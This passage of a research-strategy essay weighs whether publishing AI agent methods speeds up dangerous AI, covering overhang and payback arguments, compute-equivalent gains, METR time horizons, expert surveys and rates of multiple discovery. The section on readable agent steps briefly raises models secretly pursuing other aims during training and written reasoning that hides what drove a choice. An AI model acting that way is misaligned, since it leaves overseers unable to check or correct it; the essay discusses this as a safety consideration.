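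The reply is plausible about individuals, but the participant didn't estimate how much time they save. In 2023 one critic tried to estimate the effect of founding a lab, guessing that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over the previous nine months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Their opponent pointed out that releasing a product three months early doesn't bring all later AI forward by three months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working on the next model.

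Money may have been replaceable too. One of Anthropic's early investors, who worries about AI risk, said that the founders could easily have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, though safety-minded investors might have helped them recruit. An investor has a motive to believe this, but prominent AI founders do seem to find money easily. Sutskever's company, which has safety in its name, raised its $3 billion without a product. It also shows that safety-minded people are still founding AI companies, so the argument also applies today.

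### What the two sides would expect to see

The two sides disagree about what labs would have done if an outside group had not published its method. A lab's adoption of the method doesn't settle this, because both sides expect labs to use good ideas from outside. If labs would find most ideas anyway, their internal records should often show the same method under development at about the time an outside group published it. Some of those records should contain nothing similar for years if a small group can be decisive. Outsiders rarely see such records, but they can sometimes compare groups that worked in secret and published later.

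Researchers can also test later methods on old models. If useful ideas lie unused, many methods should work well on models that were available years before anyone tried them, whereas if progress depends mainly on compute, a method should catch on soon after models become able to use it. They could settle much of the argument about chain-of-thought prompting by trying it on successive generations of models and noting when it first gave a large benefit.

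If LeCun is right about world models, labs that rely on language models will get stuck on physical tasks and then turn to methods like AMI's. If the opposing view is right, they will either manage without those methods or develop their own versions before they get stuck.

Evidence about typical papers is unlikely to settle the question, because both sides can agree that most papers make almost no difference. Suppose that 99 out of a hundred planning papers each bring capable agents forward by one day, and the other by two years. The average is about eight days, close to the nine days in the example of twenty-one equally placed groups. A study of ten of these papers chosen at random would have a 90% chance of missing the two-year one.

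## The view that early progress on agents is partly paid back later

The lead gained from even a decisive idea may shrink over time. Suppose the researcher's planning method puts agents six months ahead of where they would have been. Part of that lead may disappear before agents become dangerous, because companies would have made the same easy improvement later, in a rush. The part that disappears is called payback. On this view, her paper could make capable agents arrive sooner and still do no net harm, if the time regained later is valuable enough.

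Suppose only a few people work on scaffolds, and they find one easy improvement a month. An outsider publishes three at once, which puts the field three months ahead. Two years later, models are much stronger and companies have hired more people to work on agents, so the field finds six improvements a month. At that rate, it would have found the outsider's three in two weeks, so its lead has shrunk from three months to two weeks. The payback is the 2.5 months lost, or about 0.83 days for each day gained. If the field finds improvements at a rate r now and R later, the payback per day gained is 1 − r/R.

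### Christiano's numbers

Christiano applied this argument to agents in July 2023. He was encouraging ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR, to publish more about what agents could and couldn't do, even if some details helped others build better ones. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, he argued, there was an "overhang", meaning that a small extra investment could make AI much more capable. He compared the neglected improvements to "dry tinder" because the incentives to make that investment would grow as models improved.

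He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day of safety work is about twice as valuable once AI systems are very powerful. If p is the later slowdown in days and v is the value of a later day relative to a day now, the net effect of a one-day speedup on safety work is −1 + p × v. His central guesses give −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. Capable agents still arrive half a day early, but the half day that safety researchers regain later is worth as much as the day they lose now.

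With no payback, the net effect is −1 whatever a later day is worth. With a payback of 0.9 and a later day worth twice as much as today, it is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8, so speeding up agents would be clearly good. The range that Christiano found reasonable therefore runs from a total loss to a large gain. The table gives the net effect for other values, in days of safety work at today's value.

| Payback per day gained | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
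|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

A negative payback means that the early gain grows, so the field loses time twice.

The figure of one half is a judgment, but an earlier thought experiment of Christiano's leads to the same number. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, AI might have reached its early-2023 level in 2018, five years early. Further growth would have been slower because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and been paying for large training runs.

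AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a leading lab that pauses larger training runs and then resumes them. The lab may catch up with where it would have been, or it may only continue at its old rate. For an early gain, full catch-up corresponds to a payback of 1, and continuing at the old rate corresponds to a payback of 0. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. A little evidence supports the low end. A researcher who replied to Christiano had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed the percentage rate of progress afterwards, but called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

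The claim that later time is worth more has better support. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), pointed out that before GPT-3 alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and worked on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments. Christiano's own follow-ups to RLHF also had to wait for larger models. He thought the difference between earlier and later time was even greater for policy, because governments respond to what AI can already do. He expected the value of a day to double several more times. This history makes it plausible that v is above 1, but it doesn't show that v is 2.

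### What has to happen for the payback to arrive

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by Conjecture's staff, rejects the argument on the grounds that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. That is true, but it is consistent with Christiano's argument, which was about how much of the speedup would last.

A commenter on their post made a stronger objection, that closing an overhang early is obviously good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early doesn't cause further progress. The second condition is hard to meet, because an impressive agent attracts investors, and people who have longer to use it have more new ideas. Because of these knock-on effects, meaning lasting progress caused by a temporary lead, slower progress later offsets less of the early gain. Someone else replied to Christiano that practice matters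 too, because people who spend years building agents will know how to make better use of stronger models when they arrive.

The commenter also considered a case where an overhang is the only thing holding back dangerous AI. Closing it sooner would then lose time that could not be regained later. The researcher's method might be harmless if agents still need years of model improvements, but harmful if they lack only good planning.

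Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect of speeding up agents, and his tentative guess that it was positive depended partly on a separate claim about the safety of agents. He said he would "strongly discourage" anyone from pursuing it as a way to improve safety, because capabilities researchers would look for the same improvements anyway and one more person would add little. A few months earlier, he had written that faster AI progress in general was probably harmful by then, though less harmful than people assumed.

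In July he argued mainly for publishing measurements of what agents can do. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration it caused. His estimate doesn't carry over to the researcher's paper, because a better planning method helps governments and safety teams much less in this way than a careful test of existing agents does.

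In March 2026, people were still arguing about what Christiano meant. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised the overhang argument in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) as one of several ideas that rely too heavily on economic reasoning. He first described it as speeding up AI now to prevent overhangs. A commenter objected that Christiano had said speeding up AI was generally bad. Ngo agreed that his wording was mildly misleading and changed it to say that preventing overhangs can "largely offset" the harm. The commenter still thought this went too far, because preventing overhangs only reduces the harm, and the work needs some other benefit to do more good than harm. Christiano had commented on other parts of a draft Ngo showed him, but he may not have noticed this sentence, so his silence is weak evidence of his current view.

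Ngo also wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used an overhang of computing power to justify faster progress until pushing for more chips became more useful. The argument can be sound even if people use it selectively, but it is convenient for anyone who wants to build better agents, and nobody has measured the later slowdown it depends on.

### Readable agents and end-to-end training

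Christiano also claimed that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant agents that split a task into steps people can understand and pass readable text from one step to the next. An agent planning a trip might write "check the last train from the airport", look up the answer, and then write "compare hotels near the station". A supervisor can read each step and stop the agent before it buys anything.

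Christiano gave several reasons. The language model chooses steps a person would approve of, so it would avoid sub-plans people find unacceptable. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score, which an AI system might learn to raise in ways its designers didn't want. And a good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. He thought weaker models were less likely to secretly pursue other aims while behaving well during training.

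Training a powerful model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just trained one can immediately run many copies as AI researchers. The 2023 post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that pausing work on software could make the resulting burst of progress much faster, and that work on scaffolds might have the further benefit of slowing it. The post's model is deliberately simple, and its conclusion applies to a scenario in which powerful AI arrives soon.

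Christiano's comparison holds the level of capability fixed. His argument is good if companies use better scaffolds instead of larger models. But a company that reads the researcher's paper can put her scaffold around its largest model, which makes the agent more capable without making the model inside it any safer. Christiano acknowledged that better agents would also attract more investment in AI generally.

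In the comments, Habryka disagreed with Christiano about how companies would build agents. He predicted more end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for finishing a whole task and lets it find the steps by trial and error. He expected developers to train models to make long plans in complicated, game-like environments, and he thought this would be among the worst ways to build agents that people could check. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, probably less than RLHF. He expected larger gains from written reasoning and tools, and thought that even models trained end to end would still use steps that at least looked understandable.

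Habryka also said he knew of no natural task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat good prompting. Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, as a counterexample, because tests that removed parts of its scaffold had shown that those parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but still guessed that OpenAI would solve such a problem mostly with reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding.

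Christiano's prediction about training has held up well. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described "an entire supply chain" of companies that build reinforcement-learning environments, where AI models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Christiano was also right that written reasoning and tools would remain important, and frontier agents still use both. But his safety argument depended on developers using readable steps instead of end-to-end training, and they have combined the two. A model rewarded for completing bookings may still write out its steps, but the reward doesn't require those steps to show everything that influenced its choice.

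### The argument in 2026

The same supply chain suggests that agents are no longer neglected. Christiano explained in a footnote why this matters. Speeding up every kind of progress by a day brings powerful AI one day closer, so the payback must average zero across all of them. The payback tends to be positive where investment is low, because spending there can easily grow later, and negative where investment is already high. He guessed that it was positive for all software and well below zero for computer chips.

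Labs don't publish what they spend on agents, but Anthropic alone spends about $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so the contrast between billions for models and millions for agents is probably out of date. If the field finds improvements to agents only 20% faster in the critical period than it does now, the payback is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17. If a day in that period is still worth twice as much as a day now, the net effect is about −0.67, so two-thirds of the harm remains. If the easy improvements are running out and the field will find fewer later, the payback is negative. Christiano's guess about software makes that less likely, but he made it when agents barely worked.

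The value of later time may also have changed. In 2023, a later day was worth twice as much as a present one, partly because AI systems were still too weak for safety researchers to study the failures they feared most. That difference shrinks as the dangerous period gets closer, and Christiano said that faster progress could be significantly harmful if dangerous AI was very near. If the two days are worth the same, a speedup is beneficial only if the payback is more than 1. Someone who expects governments to act only in the last few months could still defend valuing a later day two or four times as much as a present one.

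The speedup from some outside work may still be largely offset by slower progress later. Christiano thought this was especially true of ideas like RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, which are fairly obvious and quick to put to use, so companies that miss them can soon catch up. The researcher's click-predicting scaffold is an idea of this kind if labs have overlooked it. A stack of world models that needs years of experiments and new training data fits this description less well, because a lab that started late couldn't catch up in a few weeks. The longer labs would have gone without an outside idea, the less of its speedup will be offset later.

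## How speedup estimates are calculated

In a simple model, the speedup from an outside idea depends most on how long a lab would have gone without it. Suppose a researcher publishes a planning method that makes agents as good as they would otherwise have been g months later. A lab starts using the method d months after publication. Without her paper, the lab would have had its own version in use after L months. The paper therefore gives the lab a head start of L − d months, or none if the lab would have been just as quick by itself. During the head start, the lab works faster by a fraction k, because better agents help its staff or bring in revenue. Once the lab would have had the method anyway, the g-month gain ends, and the lab is left k × (L − d) months ahead because of the faster work.

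With g = 2, d = 2 and L = 6, the lab's head start lasts four months. If the lab works 5% faster during that time, the knock-on effect is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 months, or about six days. If no lab would ever have found the method, the gain is the full two months. Payback would reduce either figure.

The six days apply only to milestones that come well after the lab would have had the method anyway. Suppose agents would have learned to book trips reliably in month five without her paper, but learn to in month three with it. That milestone comes two months early, while one due in 2030 would come only six days early. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the model and still disagree about whether to publish, because one expects dangerous agents within months and the other doesn't.

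The six-day estimate doesn't depend on g, the value of the method. A method worth four months would give the same six days, unless it also sped the lab up more during the head start. This is awkward because g is the only one of these numbers that an outsider can measure. Labs rarely publish d, nobody observes L (though cases of multiple discovery give some evidence about it), and the 5% is a guess. Most people who have estimated a speedup have skipped the model and guessed the answer more directly.

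### Share of effort

Christiano estimated the speedup from his own work in a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he added long after the post because people had interpreted it so differently. He made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of the 1,461 days in those four years is about 4.4 days.

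Christiano also guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. If he ranked fiftieth and caused 0.3% of all progress, the top fifty people together caused at least 15%. That is a large share, though a few people decide what the largest projects try. He didn't think that even a week's acceleration would have done major harm, because in 2018 people were doing so little each week to reduce the risks from AI.

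When outside research's share of progress is hard to judge, an estimate can start from its share of labour, but 10% more labour doesn't produce 10% more progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better software, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. If outside groups add 10% to the labour that goes into better agents but add no compute, software improves about 4.9% faster. If software accounts for half of all progress, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes, overall progress is about 2.4% faster. That saves nine days for every year the outside groups work, or about two hours per project if they do a hundred projects a year.

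An average like this assigns the same two hours to a paper that every lab adopts and to one that nobody reads. It also counts work that others would soon have done. Christiano may have allowed for this in his guess, but he didn't say so. Shares of effort are more useful to a funder deciding how much to spend on a whole field than to a researcher deciding whether to publish one idea.

### Investment

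Habryka claimed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. In the comments on his own post, Christiano asked him how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion of it in new organisations and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that investment varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. The variation due to products was therefore $50–125 billion, and $10 billion was 8–20% of it. He thought this share was reasonable because ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of the last few years.

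Christiano had called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable" before he realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Under that definition, $10 billion was 2–5% of a $200–500 billion total, which he was probably happy to accept. He guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring advanced AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if the rise lasted only one year. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought it one to four weeks closer.

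He said the conversion depended on how fast investment was growing anyway, how quickly the returns to extra money diminish, and how much progress relies on skilled people, but he gave no values for these. If progress were proportional to investment, 2–5% more investment for one year would save 7–18 days. His answer of less than a week therefore implies that an extra dollar usually buys much less progress than the average dollar. That is reasonable, because money can't quickly produce more experienced researchers.

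Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go directly into building general AI, unlike most AI investment, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. This raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to 3–10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and from his view that the money added to other investment instead of replacing it.

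The multiplier explains most of the gap, and Habryka said he had huge uncertainty about it. He was probably right that it is above one, since a dollar spent on training large models does more for general AI than a dollar spent on a shopping app. But he offered no evidence for a multiplier of three to five rather than two or ten.

The total was also doubtful. Another commenter calculated that $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, at companies that each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people. The commenter guessed that the major companies were together investing about $50 billion. If Habryka was right about the $100 billion in new organisations, the total would be $150 billion, and ChatGPT's share would rise to nearly 7%.

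The estimated speedup also depends on when investors would have put in the money without ChatGPT. Christiano thought that people were underestimating language models and would have noticed their mistake eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. If investors would have put in the same money then, ChatGPT was responsible for only three and a half months of that investment, and the 7–18 days in the rough check shrink to 2–5 days.

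All of these figures estimate the effect of a product, but a researcher contributes a method, which accounts for only part of that effect. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make it responsible for at least 4–8 weeks of speedup. Christiano thought a substitute would have worked about as well, so RLHF's share of his one-to-four-week estimate would be small. Similarly, investors may respond to an agent that books trips well, but estimating a planning paper's contribution requires estimating how much worse the agent would have been without it.

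The exchange suggests the 5% in the simple model was generous. By Habryka's figures, the most successful AI product of its time raised investment by 2–5%, and progress increases by a smaller percentage than investment does. If the researcher's method sped a lab up by 0.3% during its head start, about what Christiano guessed for his own four years of work, the knock-on effect would shrink from six days to about nine hours.

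### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can estimate g, the value of the method itself, by running tests. The difficulty is that a test gives a score, and a five-point rise may mean a lot on one test and little on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore translated scores into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a method. The calculation has four steps:

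1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the method.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, this time with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the method would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, chain-of-thought prompting raised the maths scores of a 62-billion-parameter Google model by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train, which makes the gain about 9. Davidson and colleagues took figures like these from other people's papers and ran no experiments, so many of their results are only lower bounds. Most of the methods they examined had a gain above 5, and adapting the model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original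 training.

To turn a gain into months, one needs to know how fast labs are improving anyway. If their models improve as if training compute grew by a factor G every year, then

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(G).

A fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth if G, the yearly growth factor, is 4.1, and about 8 months if G is 12.3. The 12.3 is 4.1 multiplied by three, to account for software becoming three times as efficient each year. G should include growth in both chips and software efficiency, because a lab that waits a year gets more chips and better software.

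The newest figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Software progress is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates it at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but describes this as a guess that might change from day to day. The table uses 5-fold growth in compute throughout.

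| Software improvement per year | G | Gain of 1.25 | Gain of 5 | Gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5 | 1.7 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 15 | 1.0 months | 7.1 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 50 | 0.7 months | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
| 50-fold | 250 | 0.5 months | 3.5 months | 5.0 months |

Other estimates of software progress fall on both sides of 10-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of roughly 3- or 4-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It may overstate progress at the frontier, because a developer who is catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The formula uses the logarithm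 of G, so a large error in G has a smaller effect on the result. Moving from 3-fold to 50-fold software progress only halves the estimated number of months.

### From a test score to g

The gain itself can be a much larger source of error. Davidson and colleagues examined planning methods including LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions, tries some of them and learns from its failures. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 10, or at least seven months at the 50-fold rate. On a question-answering test they estimated a gain of about 400, or a year and a half, but they had only two data points for the trend and called the estimate very uncertain.

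LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to solve each programming problem, because it tried five options at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice for each option. Compute-equivalent gain excludes this increase because it counts only training compute. A researcher who wants to show what a model can do may not mind using that much compute, but a lab with millions of customers will. The lab may wait until the method needs less compute, which makes d longer.

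RLHF is the most extreme case. Combined with training on human-written examples, it had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, because human judges strongly preferred the result. At the 50-fold rate, that is worth more than two years. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer. Both figures can be right. Davidson and colleagues point out that the instruction-following test favors RLHF because it measures exactly what RLHF trains for, and they found no gain on many other language tests. Also, if other people would soon have done the same work, L is short and the long-run speedup is small however large g is.

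A more common error is to compare a new method with a model that has no scaffold. Suppose the researcher's scaffold has a gain of 10, but the lab already uses one with a gain of 8. Hers improves on it by a factor of 10/8, or 1.25, which corresponds to 0.7 months in the table. The same scaffold would therefore speed up a lab with no scaffold by seven months, but a lab with a similar one by only about three weeks. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that methods aimed at the same task add less when combined, so using both scaffolds would probably give a gain of less than 80 (10 × 8).

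Outside groups also have to test on models they can afford, and a method's gain can change with model size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested several known improvements on a version of GPT-2 cut down to about 165 million parameters, to separate those that help at every size from those that mainly help large models. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's gain over an older network design, the LSTM, was 6.3 for models trained with 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 for models trained with thirty times as many. A lab would have been wrong to dismiss the transformer because of the first figure. But a small test can also overstate a method's gain, so the researcher can't assume that hers will do better at a lab.

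The gain can't be calculated for some agent tasks. A language model couldn't book a trip without a scaffold, however much compute was used to train it, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues also lacked suitable data to estimate the gain from several planning methods, including tree of thoughts, in which a model searches over alternative lines of reasoning. They suggested comparing one scaffold with another on the same tasks, but found little data of that kind in 2023.

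### Task time horizons

METR's tests of AI agents avoid this difficulty because METR always runs the model inside a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

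Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the conversion to months is the same as before, with the yearly growth in time horizon as G. It is easier to do with doublings:

months = doubling time in months × log₂(new horizon / old horizon).

Suppose a model's time horizon is four hours in a standard scaffold and six in the researcher's own. That is a factor of 1.5, or 0.585 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend METR originally found was a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, her scaffold's gain equals 4.1 months of progress. Recent progress has been faster, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit for the period since 2023 is a doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. At that rate, the gain equals about 75 days of progress, or 61 to 92 days over the interval.

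This comes closer to answering her question than compute-equivalent gain does, because the same model does the same tasks in both scaffolds. But it still gives only g, and only for the standard scaffold she chose.

She would also have to use a fairly weak model, because METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert, METR also reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Results from a weak model might not apply to stronger ones, since a scaffold that helps a model with a four-hour time horizon may not help one that already plans well without it.

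Newer models have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A method that added 2 points would equal 1.7 months of progress at the faster rate and 4 months at the slower one.

In each of these conversions, a method is worth fewer months when everything else improves faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. A method that would have been worth five months at the old pace would be worth two and a half at the new one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1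 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, which would make the method worth between 4.5 and 1.7 months. With models from other labs included, the estimate is 1.4 times the old pace, which would make the method worth 3.6 months.

### Expert judgment

Experts who are asked the right question can account for things that none of these formulas include. In 2023 Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models and agents could do in the real world. She expected the work to speed up AI, by showing investors what was possible or by helping developers test their ideas, but thought the benefits were larger. To check whether others agreed, she sent a survey to 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

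Thirty people replied. Eleven considered the plan positive on balance, fourteen leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions were less favourable, with sixteen positive and eleven torn. Cotra had good reason to go ahead, since hardly anyone in the group would have stopped her.

The survey didn't estimate the speedup in days, because it asked only whether the funding would do more good than harm. One person could have said yes because they expected the work to speed up AI by an hour, and another because they expected a month but thought the information was worth it. Their answers would look the same even though their estimates differed by a factor of about 700. Habryka, who leaned positive, came closest to giving a quantity. He said it would be bad if the money paid for a $5 million training run on many game environments, but that smaller runs costing less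 than $1 million were probably fine.

Survey estimates of speedup can be unreliable because they depend on how the question is asked. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports a survey of five researchers about how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems took over all the research. Asked for the total, they gave answers from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same researchers instead estimated the separate sources of the speedup, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean was 14, nearly three times as high.

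Lab staff know more about their own work, but their estimates have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

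The most useful question for the researcher would be about L alone, such as how long engineers at a lab would have taken to develop her method. But to ask them, she would have to describe the method, which would give it to the lab. She can safely ask about methods that are already public, including when the engineers' own teams had started on something similar.

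## How soon others find the same idea

An engineer can easily misremember when a project began, and few outsiders are in a position to ask. Past discoveries can be used instead. When two groups find the same thing independently, the gap between their dates shows roughly how long the world would have waited without the first group. Scholars have collected such pairs for more than a century, and AI research has several.

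### Multiple discovery in science

The best-known gap between two inventors with the same idea was a few hours. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876 and beat Elisha Gray to the patent office the same day, according to an account by the writer Brian Potter that (Roughly) Daily (2025) reposted. Without Bell, Gray would still have applied to patent the telephone that afternoon.

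In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that once the preconditions exist, an invention is inevitable and doesn't depend on any one inventor. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 such cases in 1961, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. In about a fifth of them the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten years or more apart.

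The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams independently invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. But a list of simultaneous inventions can't show how many ideas only one team found, and people who compile such lists start from famous inventions.

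The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that luck alone could produce lists like these. Suppose that, over some period, independent groups find each findable idea an average of μ times. If only chance decides who finds what, the share of ideas found exactly k times is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The lists leave out ideas that nobody found or that only one person found. But in this model the number of triple discoveries divided by the number of double ones is μ/3, so μ can still be estimated from the lists. Simonton's estimate was about 0.8. At that value, 45% of findable ideas go unfound in the period, 36% have one discoverer, 14% have two and 5% have three or more. The model also assumes that groups find ideas independently, so when one researcher finds an idea, there is a 45% chance that nobody else will find it in the same period. There can therefore be hundreds of multiple discoveries even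 if nearly half of findable ideas go unfound. The weak point is that the period has no fixed length, because the lists mix discoveries made hours apart with others made decades apart.

Counts that start from all the work in a field give much lower rates of duplication. The economist Matt Clancy collected several in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of new technical terms first appeared in two or more papers in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high because some of those papers share an author. The US patent office issued 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014 on who had invented something first, compared with 6.3 million successful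 applications from roughly that period.

Michael Bikard of the business school INSEAD looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery. He used a computer to search the medical literature for pairs that later authors repeatedly cited together inside the same brackets, and found 10,927. Many twins had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. The method works only for papers with enough citations, so it is better for comparing what happens to twins after publication than for estimating how common they are.

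The clearest evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure before publication to a shared database, which hides it until release, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either can see the other's, neither can have copied the finished result. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such cases between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

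### From a scoop rate to a waiting time

Clancy used these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an abandoned idea. If another group has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will within twenty years. At 2.5% a year, the average wait is about forty years. On this evidence, most papers are far less replaceable than Ogburn and Thomas thought.

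How soon others find the same idea depends heavily on the period the 2–3% covers. Clancy assumed a year, or two years in a more cautious version. Hill and Stein's 3% is the chance that a rival gets there first in the few months between submission and publication. If that gap is four months, the risk is about 9% a year, the average wait is eleven years, and the chance of waiting at least twenty years is only 16%. The simple model of a speedup used a lead time of six months. For the average wait to be that short, the chance that someone else publishes within a year would have to be about 86%, far above anything in these counts.

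The researcher's planning method differs from a typical paper, though. Scientists crowd around problems that look important. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Competition also makes people hurry. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive races uploaded their results two months sooner than teams working on less important proteins, and did worse work. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance each year of being found by someone else, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody finds it within twenty years. He expects the longest waits for important ideas that didn't look important beforehand.

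An agent that books trips reliably looks important to everyone, so other groups are probably close to building the same click-predicting scaffold. But researchers tend to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate their chance of being scooped between submission and publication, and the average answer was 27%, nine times the rate in the database. The researcher should therefore give less weight to her feeling that a lab is about to publish the same thing.

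Merton himself didn't think discoveries were inevitable in all circumstances. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians count the people who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. If twenty groups looked for a method and two found it, five groups might have taken much longer to find it. He also noted that a published finding can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again. A lab might therefore overlook the researcher's paper and pick up the same method from the next group to publish it.

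### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948 while at Bell Labs. Engineers then generally thought that different kinds of signal needed different equipment. Shannon showed that a channel has a single capacity, whatever kind of message it carries, and nobody else seems to have been close to this. Once he had published it, nobody had any reason to work it out again, so there is no later independent discovery from which to estimate how long it would have taken without him.

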